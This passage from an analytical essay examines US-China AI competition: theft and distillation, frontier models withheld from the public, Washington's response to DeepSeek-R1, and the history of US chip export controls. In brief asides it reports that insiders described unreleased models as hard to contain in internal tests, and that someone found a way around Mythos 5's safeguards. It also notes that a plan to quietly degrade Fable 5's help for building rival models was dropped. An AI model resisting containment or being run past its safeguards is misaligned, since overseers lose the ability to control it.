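Researchers also come under suspicion. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative, which targeted economic espionage, investigated many academics. For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and those who thought about leaving did not necessarily go.

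Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that he later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. If such cases persuade even a few senior researchers to return to China, those researchers could legally take back more useful knowledge than Ding's files contained. AI engineers may be harder to scare off than academics because they earn far more and can choose among several employers in the same city.

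## Models that are never released

Theft seems to have done little for China's catch-up so far, but it would matter more if American companies stopped selling their best models and only used them internally or shared them with selected partners. This would make the models harder to distil, since a follower can distil only a model that it can query. It would also make new ideas harder to copy, since a follower copies an idea sooner once it has seen the idea work.

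How much a withheld model hides depends on what its developer says about it.

| What the developer does | Can a follower distil the model? | Does a follower know what is possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells it to the public | Yes, until the developer closes its accounts | Yes |
| Announces it but gives it only to partners | Only through a partner's access | Yes |
| Uses it internally and says nothing | No | Only through leaks |

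The last case is the only one in which a follower has to rely on espionage or on researchers who change jobs, and researchers who leave an American lab often join another American one. In 2026 the leading companies moved from the first case towards the second, and in some instances towards the third.

### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called an "unusual move". The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The aim was to let maintainers of important software find its flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later added about 150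 organisations in more than 15 countries.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards for general use, and kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

Some of Fable 5's safeguards were aimed at rivals. A weaker model answers when a filter detects a request about hacking or dangerous biology, or an apparent attempt at distillation. Anthropic also planned to make Fable 5 less useful for building frontier models, without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after protests, and users now see when the weaker model takes over, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A company can therefore sell a model and still withhold the ability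 that would most help a follower.

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using it or Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) relays reports that Amazon had told the government about a way around Mythos 5's safeguards, and that this made the White House worry about Chinese access. The government later lifted the controls, and Fable 5 seems to have returned on 1 July, the date Moonshot's Randy Xian gave for its release.

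Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the American accusation is right, a model of a class Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell in April was helping to train a Chinese competitor by July. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output, but even that price would not have prevented this.

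### Did withholding Mythos slow anyone down?

In April, Anthropic's Logan Graham expected abilities like Mythos's to become widely available within six to 24 months. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos in hacking after only five months, whereas scaling01 had forecast that catching up in general ability would take 11.

On Anthropic's own account, Z.ai abandoned its attempt to distil Fable 5, the public sibling of Mythos Preview, so it matched the withheld model at hacking without much help from either. This counts against the view that followers depend on distilling the latest model, though Z.ai could still have learned a lot from older Claude models and from knowing that an AI could hack that well. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public seems to have given defenders about five months, which is no longer than the usual lag behind released models.

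The result applies to models that a developer announces. It is weaker evidence about a model that nobody outside the company has heard of, because a follower would not know what to aim for.

### The pauses of November

By November the companies had models well ahead of those on sale. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, and hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Insiders worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical, but there was also public evidence of the models' abilities. A mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased Claude to prove the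 Riemann hypothesis.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next model and had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports.

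Stopping public releases while staff keep using the new models widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what it sells, but limiting internal use reduces the advantage Anthropic gets from that gap.

Anthropic's experimental waiting period belongs with the second kind. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same model, they estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would slow progress by only two or three days. If they are right,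 the pace of progress depends most on how soon a company can use each new model to develop the next.

### A secret about cryptography

In July, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published the details in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

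Anthropic handled the next discovery very differently. On 5 December it issued a joint statement with OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) saying that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

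The companies withheld their methods, but every government now knows from their statement that such weaknesses exist, that an AI can find them and that two teams have done so independently. This is the "four minute mile" effect again, and the companies seem to expect it, since they add that "American labs are not the only research labs". Withholding the dates may also conceal the size of each company's lead, because anyone who knew when a company made its discovery could estimate how long it has had a model that strong.

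### Why the real lag could grow unseen

Published estimates of the lag compare models that outsiders can test. If a leader keeps its best model private and uses it to speed up its own research, its lead can grow while the published lag stays the same.

Suppose a follower starts five units behind the leader and gains one unit a month. The leader has a withheld model that speeds up its research by half, so it gains 1.5 units a month internally. It releases only enough to keep its public models five units ahead of the follower.

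| Months passed | Leader's best model | Leader's best public model | Follower's best model | Published lag | Real lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 6 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 12 | 23 | 17 | 12 | 5 months | 11 months |

The real lag is the time the follower would need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's best model. Within a year, this lag exceeds the ten months at which the crash programme in the earlier example became worthwhile. If withheld models did not speed up the leader's progress, the leader could still be ahead by however long it holds each model back, but that extra lead would not keep growing.

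The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), expects the gap to widen for commercial reasons as well. He points out that a public release takes a lot of work that does nothing for AI research, such as building filters, dealing with lawyers and cloud partners, and training the model to design slides. Each release might also provoke a backlash from workers who lose their jobs and from governments. A company that thinks superintelligence is close stands to earn far more from reaching it first than from selling its current model for a few more months. And if progress doubles in speed, a three-month gap will contain what used to be six months of work.

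All this depends on how much AI accelerates AI research, and the companies' accounts conflict. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically" faster since about the summer.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. Yet on 29 November The News International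 reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements could be true. An index could look steady because help from AI kept it from flattening out. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining why Gemini models were coming out faster, and an executive in that position may be inclined to credit self-improvement. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements, though Google DeepMind chose what to measure. It suggests that the speed-up at one of the three leading companies was small as of the autumn, and a small speed-up makes the figures in the table grow much more slowly. The report does not cover Anthropic or OpenAI, which have produced the most striking unreleased results.

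### What pushes models out

A company that withholds a model makes no sales from it, and a competitor may sell an equally good one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 only nine weeks after it withheld Mythos Preview.

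Investors have not yet punished a company for delaying a model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and buyers may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased model was good.

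Secrecy also requires money and staff. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Strict secrecy could be a much greater burden if it kept foreign researchers away from the best models, as the June order briefly did.

The secrecy is also not very good. Rumours of a breakthrough against encryption were going round the industry the weekend before Amodei's essay, about a week before the companies confirmed that they had found something. News of an advance seems to get out quickly even if the method stays inside the company. Competition and leaks will probably limit most hidden leads to months, unless one company gets so far ahead that it no longer worries about the others.

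### What a follower sees

The reassuring view of fast following depends on both governments knowing that the lag is short. In the earlier example, sabotage made sense for the follower only if it expected to trail by more than ten months. Suppose the follower sees a five-month lag between released models but suspects that the leader is secretly 20 months ahead. If it puts the chance of that at one in three, it expects to trail by ten months on average, and sabotage breaks even. If it puts the chance any higher, sabotage makes sense, even if the real lag is five months.

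Beijing has some reason for suspicion. The American companies say openly that they are holding back stronger models. The cryptographic findings are more worrying for Beijing, because the companies took them to a government whose National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A Chinese official cannot tell from any of this whether China's own systems are exposed.

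Washington could have kept the weaknesses secret. By announcing them, it gave everyone, including China, a reason to replace vulnerable cryptography, which reduces any advantage the NSA might have gained by keeping quiet.

A hidden lead also does little to deter a rival. Anthropic argues that a wide American advantage would discourage aggression, but a rival that doesn't know about the advantage can't be discouraged by it, and one that only suspects it may be frightened instead. American officials could face the same uncertainty if Chinese companies keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic says they have begun to do.

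Patel proposes forbidding a company to use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. He argues that a company that considers a model too risky for the public should be even more afraid of letting it design the next one. Under this rule, a follower would know roughly where it stands, because no company could get more than about one generation ahead of what it sells. The follower could also distil the released models. Patel suggests that these models might refuse to help with frontier AI research, much as Anthropic tried with Fable 5, but a follower could still train on their other answers.

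## How Washington reacted to DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, and Washington learned from it that China was closer to the United States in AI than many Americans had assumed. Beijing, by contrast, can only guess at the models that American companies withhold. Washington's reaction over the following months is an early test of whether catch-up calms or alarms the leading country.

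If the reassuring view is right, DeepSeek-R1 should have convinced American leaders that a lead was worth less than they had thought. We would then expect less urgency, an offer of talks or looser export controls. The case for a wide lead and the escalation view both predict bans, new controls and more talk of a race. Washington's reaction can therefore be evidence against the reassuring view, but it can't show which of the other two is right.

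DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office. The timing makes it harder to tell which of Washington's policy changes were reactions to R1, because a new administration changes many policies whatever China does.

### What was already under way

Several measures look like replies to R1 but were not. In its last days the Biden administration issued a rule on the sale of American AI chips around the world. On his first full day in office Trump announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres with $500 billion of private money, and promised investment "at levels that nobody has really ever seen before" (*Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025). Within days he revoked Biden's main order on AI and signed another, which led to the AI Action Plan of July.

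R1 was already public by then, but the administration seems not to have grasped its importance. Meyer (2025), in Fortune, wrote that the administration appeared as "blindsided" as investors were a week later. Talk of a race predated R1, since the USCC had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI in 2024.

### Investors and the president

American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value on Monday 27 January, according to Meyer. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, and Nusca (2025) reported that no company in American history had lost so much market value in a day.

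R1 made investors worry about profits, because strong models might need fewer chips and an expensive lead might earn less than they had hoped. This is close to the reassuring argument that quick copying makes it less valuable to be first. But if AI companies had agreed, they would have cut their spending on new models, and instead they went on to build bigger data centres. A year later, Siegler (2026) described the episode in *DeepSought* as "more of a hiccup".

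Trump spoke to House Republicans in Miami that evening, mostly about immigration, taxes and tariffs. According to The American Presidency Project's transcript, he called a cheaper way of making AI "a positive" and "an asset", if the reports were true, because American companies could use it too. He then made the remark that became famous, that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries", and promised that American companies would "dominate the future like never before". Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) noted that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, took a harsher line on China at the same event.

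Trump was right that Americans could use DeepSeek's methods, as Google's work on GRPO later showed. His remarks don't clearly support either prediction, because he welcomed DeepSeek's success but also wanted to beat the company.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's firm, describes the US response as a success story in which a frightened government started a crash programme and put men on the Moon by 1969. The United States also created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and spent more on teaching science.

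But the alarm also strengthened the belief in a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes soon after he took office. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, fewer than the United States. This inferiority was one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. The false belief in a gap thus helped to produce a crisis, which is the kind of sequence that proponents of the escalation view fear.

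The Soviet Union got to space first, whereas R1 reproduced something OpenAI had shown four months earlier. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thinks the Sputnik analogy reveals more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. After Sputnik, Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist, but before R1 many of them had greatly overestimated the American lead.

### Amodei's answer

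Amodei published one of the most detailed American responses, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, within days of the market fall. He thought that investors had overreacted and that many people greatly overstated the threat to American leadership. He considered R1 less interesting than V3, which had caused far less public excitement a month earlier.

He did not regard V3 as a breakthrough either. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also thought V3 was worse than the leading American models of a year before, by about as much as if it had used half their compute. He would therefore have expected V3 to cost about an eighth as much to train as those models. The difference, in his view, was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

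Amodei expected companies to put such savings into stronger models, so chips would matter as much as before. He concluded that R1 made chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

He had already called for tighter controls a few weeks earlier, so R1 had not changed his mind. He also runs one of DeepSeek's competitors, but his essay's objection to the reassuring view doesn't depend on his motives. He argued that if both countries had equally good AI, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and combine them with its larger industrial base. China might then become more powerful even though its models were no better. The crash-programme example leaves out this possibility.

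Amodei hoped that a chip shortage in China would let the United States and its allies turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Bauschard expects that outcome to alarm Beijing.

### Bans and bills

Governments began to restrict DeepSeek before the market fell. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, lists most of the early measures.

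| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Told its members not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", at work or privately |
| 28 January | Pentagon | Began to block DeepSeek on its networks |
| 28 January | White House | Confirmed that the National Security Council was reviewing the model |
| 29 January | Senator Josh Hawley | Introduced a bill that could in effect ban DeepSeek's models in the United States |
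| About 30 January | House of Representatives | Barred staff from installing DeepSeek on official devices |
| 31 January | NASA and Texas | Banned it from agency and state devices |
| 7 February | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood | Introduced a bill to ban it from federal devices |
| 7 February | Representative Mark Green | Introduced a bill to control exports of technology to China |
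| 10 and 11 February | New York and Virginia | Banned it from state devices |

In March, Commerce Department bureaus also banned DeepSeek on government devices, and by then 21 state attorneys general had urged Congress to legislate, according to *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (Freifeld, 2025).

The reaction was fast, but banning DeepSeek from government devices is weak evidence of alarm about catch-up. Most officials worried about where the app sent its users' data, and it was the most downloaded app in the United States in late January. They would have had the same worry about a popular Chinese chatbot that was two years behind. Governments with no lead in AI to lose also reacted. A timeline by the State of Tennessee includes Italy, which banned DeepSeek on 31 January, and Taiwan, Australia and South Korea, which kept it off government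 devices.

The technology bills went beyond data protection, but R1 did not inspire all of them. Green's bill was identical to one he had introduced in 2023, though he now presented it as a response to DeepSeek.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party raised the clearest alarm. Its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025, called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee found that the app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that the model covertly censored its answers. It also judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. It recommended expanding export controls and preparing for "strategic surprise" in advanced AI.

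Some of the committee's evidence was weaker than its tone suggested. The committee said DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips "currently restricted" from export to China, but those chips may have been legal when DeepSeek bought them. Amodei said that of the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had, some were still legal, some had probably arrived before a ban and others had very likely been smuggled.

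The report opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive who dismissed claims of an 18-month American lead and said "it's closer to three months". R1 lagged o1-preview by more than four months, so the executive's estimate was too low but more accurate than 18 months.

This correction may explain why R1 caused much more alarm than V3. The lag had been shrinking for years, but to people who had believed in a long lead, most of it seemed to disappear in a week. In Powell's model, a declining power fears a large, fast shift. Officials in Washington may have reacted as if such a shift had just occurred, when they had only learned of a slower one. Other, simpler explanations are that V3 came out in the last week of December and that R1 had a popular free app that showed its reasoning.

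### What the administration did

On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan. The introduction says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and must win it "just like we won the space race" (quoted in CNAS, 2025). The Hill found the same mindset throughout the administration's AI policy and noted that outside observers generally shared it.

The body of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) proposes stricter enforcement of chip controls, for instance by using features that reveal a chip's location. It also proposes new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and tariffs against allies who sell China what American companies may not. It criticizes "onerous" regulation, as Anthropic would expect of a government in a close race. But Trump had begun to deregulate before the market fell, so R1 does not explain this part well. The plan also supports research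 on controlling AI and testing for the most dangerous capabilities.

R1 probably had more influence on the AI Action Plan's support for open-weight models. The plan says such models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that America needs leading ones "founded on American values". Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interprets this as an attempt to reverse the spread of Qwen and DeepSeek, which appeal to countries that do not want to depend on an American provider. The plan also orders tests of whether Chinese models agree with CCP positions, and CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* connects these tests to the models' growing popularity.

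Washington offered open models modest practical help. It would try to improve the market for rented compute, give researchers more access to private companies' resources and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. Developers would still decide whether to publish their weights.

Washington copied the follower's strategy by promoting American open models, a response that was neither quite calm nor quite alarmed. This fits poorly with the chip controls, because a Chinese company can download a strong American open model as easily as anyone else. Anthropic wants to widen the gap, but good American open models could help followers narrow it.

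Other decisions were softer than the plan's language. The Commerce Department said early in 2025 that it would replace Biden's rule on chip sales, but it neither enforced the old rule nor issued a new one. In April, the same week as the House committee's report, it began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China. In July it agreed to grant them.

Reuters reported in June 2026, in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, that a committee of several departments had in 2025 approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a blacklist that bars American suppliers from selling to a company without a licence. The Commerce Department had not published the listing. More than 100 other companies were also waiting to be listed, and the department had added no companies since October 2025, the longest gap in over a decade.

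Washington seems to have held back because Beijing could hurt it in trade, although the restraint resembles the calm that the reassuring view predicts. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the official in charge of export controls had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. China dominates the supply of rare earths, minerals that American carmakers, chipmakers and defence companies need. Nobody quoted by Reuters suggested that DeepSeek's success had made an American lead less valuable. Washington's restraint fits Waltz's view that the ability to retaliate keeps rivals cautious, though China's ability came from its mines and refineries.

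Congress was less cautious than the administration. In January 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the technical support Nvidia had given DeepSeek, and repeated the charges it had made in April 2025.

### What Beijing did

Chinese leaders took an interest in DeepSeek before Wall Street did. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, released R1 around noon on 20 January and then went to a meeting with Premier Li Qiang about the government's annual report, according to Geopolitechs. He was the only guest from a company that builds large language models. He was one of nine people asked to speak, according to *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, a Reuters profile in Business Recorder. Officials must have chosen him before anyone knew how the world would receive R1, perhaps because of DeepSeek's earlier model, V3.

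On 17 February Liang also attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and private business leaders. A media arm of the state broadcaster confirmed his presence, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*. Fortune (2025) reports that six executives gave speeches, but Liang was not one of them. The guests also included the heads of Tencent, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD, so the meeting was a gesture to private business in general rather than a reward for R1.

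Beijing let DeepSeek keep publishing its weights. Three days after Trump's Action Plan, Li told a conference in Shanghai that China wanted to share its progress in AI, and he proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But Beijing reportedly limited travel by leading researchers and some of DeepSeek's staff, which suggests that it guarded the people behind the models more closely than the models.

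In April Xi was still calling for self-reliance in chips, even though R1's success might have led China to relax and its public diplomacy sounded confident. The Reuters profile called Liang his country's hope of overcoming an "ever-tightening noose" of American export controls. R1 may have persuaded some Chinese leaders that they could live with the controls, but it gave them no reason to expect the controls to end.

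### From R1 to Kimi K3

The events of 2025 weigh against the idea that a short lag is calming in itself. After R1, Washington showed no less urgency and did not open talks with Beijing on AI. Where it did loosen controls or hold back, the known reasons had to do with trade. But the record does not show that R1 started a race either, since the big data-centre plans, the slogans and the campaign for tighter chip controls all predated it. We also cannot know how Washington would have acted in the first half of 2025 without R1, or under a different president.

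Kimi K3 caused alarm in July 2026 as quickly as DeepSeek-R1 had in January 2025, but this time the administration led the reaction. Within a week, the Treasury Secretary was threatening Moonshot, the model's developer, with sanctions. When Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, Silicon Valley began to argue about whether to ban Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A ban on government phones, the favoured response in 2025, would do little about a model that American companies can download and run on their own servers.

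The complaint also changed. In 2025 most officials talked about user data, and only some about stolen technology. In 2026 the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude came first, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about K3's closeness to the frontier and how much was about how Moonshot got there. Unlike in 2025, the two governments also had an AI dialogue at stake, planned for September.

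## US chip controls before and after each Chinese advance

Chip controls cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, so they are a better test of how much a Chinese advance alarms the government than keeping DeepSeek off government phones, which cost Washington almost nothing. If the escalation view is right, we would expect Washington to tighten the controls after strong Chinese releases and seldom relax them while the gap is narrow.

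The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. The table lists the main changes since 2022, with dates from the Federal Register, the government's official journal, or official announcements. The last column gives the most recent notable Chinese advance before each change.

| Date | Change | Direction | Chinese advance beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter | None in AI models |
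| 25 October 2023 | Wider limits on chips, and licences for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Tighter | Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, September |
| 5 December 2024 | More limits on chipmaking, and 140 additions to the Entity List | Tighter | Preview of DeepSeek's reasoning model, November |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule on chip sales worldwide | Tighter | DeepSeek V3, December |
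| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | DeepSeek R1, January |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | DeepSeek R1, January |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Updated R1, May |
| 29 September 2025 | Entity List extended to affiliates of listed companies | Tighter | Kimi K2 and an updated Qwen3, July |
| 10 November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended for a year | Looser | Kimi K2 Thinking, November |
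| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed for a 25 per cent share | Looser | Kimi K2 Thinking, November |
| 31 May 2026 | Memo on sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Restated | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, April |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for renting out computing power abroad | Tighter | Kimi K3, July, and K3.1 Pro, October |

Seven of the 12 changes tightened the controls, four loosened them and one restated an existing rule. All but the first came within four months of a Chinese advance. Because that includes all four loosenings, the timing is not good evidence for the escalation view. From late 2024 Chinese developers released strong models so often that almost any decision in Washington would have followed one. The reasons for each decision are more informative than its timing.

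### Controls that came before the catch-up

The first controls came before any strong Chinese model. Washington announced them almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says they aimed to restrict exports that would help China's military modernisation and surveillance. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes a broader aim of strangling China's AI industry. Washington was trying to prevent China from catching up, so a closing gap cannot have started the cycle.

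The rule of October 2023 fits the escalation view better. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Huawei released its Mate 60 Pro phone that September with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the level at which the controls were supposed to stop Chinese factories. But the same analysis gives another reason for revising the rules, which is that BIS had relied heavily on limiting the speed of connections between chips, and manufacturers could easily get round this. Nvidia's H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, was legal because of its slower connections, so the 2023 rule also closed a gap that an American company had used.

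The December 2024 package added limits on chipmaking equipment and put 140 companies and organisations on the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model on 20 November, too late to have prompted such a long and technical set of rules. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the package as one of a series of rules issued in the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of Trump's. A departing government that wants its policy to last has a reason to act quickly, regardless of what its rivals do.

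The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was the most ambitious of these. It extended chip licensing across the world and, for the first time, controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS issued it before the alarm over R1. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, less than four months after R1, amid protests from chip companies and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the administration had only wanted to respond to DeepSeek, it could have kept the rule its predecessor had already written.

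### Chips as bargaining material

In April 2025 Washington began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall under the existing limits. The timing suggests a reaction to R1, but Washington was also raising its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent that month. Three months later it let the sales resume. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, attributes the reversal to intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. In August the government announced that it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales, an arrangement that makes it hard to see the H20 as a grave danger to national security.

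The changes that autumn show the influence of the trade dispute more clearly. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, which would have covered thousands of subsidiaries. Ten days later Beijing announced sweeping new controls on rare earths, including some products made abroad with Chinese minerals. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) carried out the American side of the agreement.

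A week after the summit, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. In December Trump nevertheless announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20 by BIS's measure. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) links this easing to the summit and notes that Trump called the 25 per cent payment a tariff.

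BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but now promised to judge each application on its merits. It also capped the volume a company could sell to China at half its volume to American customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time.

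These decisions are hard to reconcile with a simple spiral, because followers can copy ideas but not chips, and a frightened leader would be especially reluctant to sell them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that the H200 policy would help China develop better frontier models. Supporters of the sales, above all Huang, argued that American companies should compete for Chinese customers so that Chinese chipmakers did not win them all. The wish for revenue and the fear of losing rare earths do not depend on how close Chinese models are to American ones.

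### The rule on rented computing power

While Washington was allowing more sales to China, it had left the rules for Chinese companies abroad unclear. The 2023 controls required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies based in China and to their subsidiaries elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. When the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. According to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, including for Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell.

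The memo changed little for anyone who rented chips. BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing work if they were otherwise following the rules. A Chinese company could not buy a Blackwell server in Malaysia without a licence, but it could pay a Malaysian company for time on one.

In November BIS closed most of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence.

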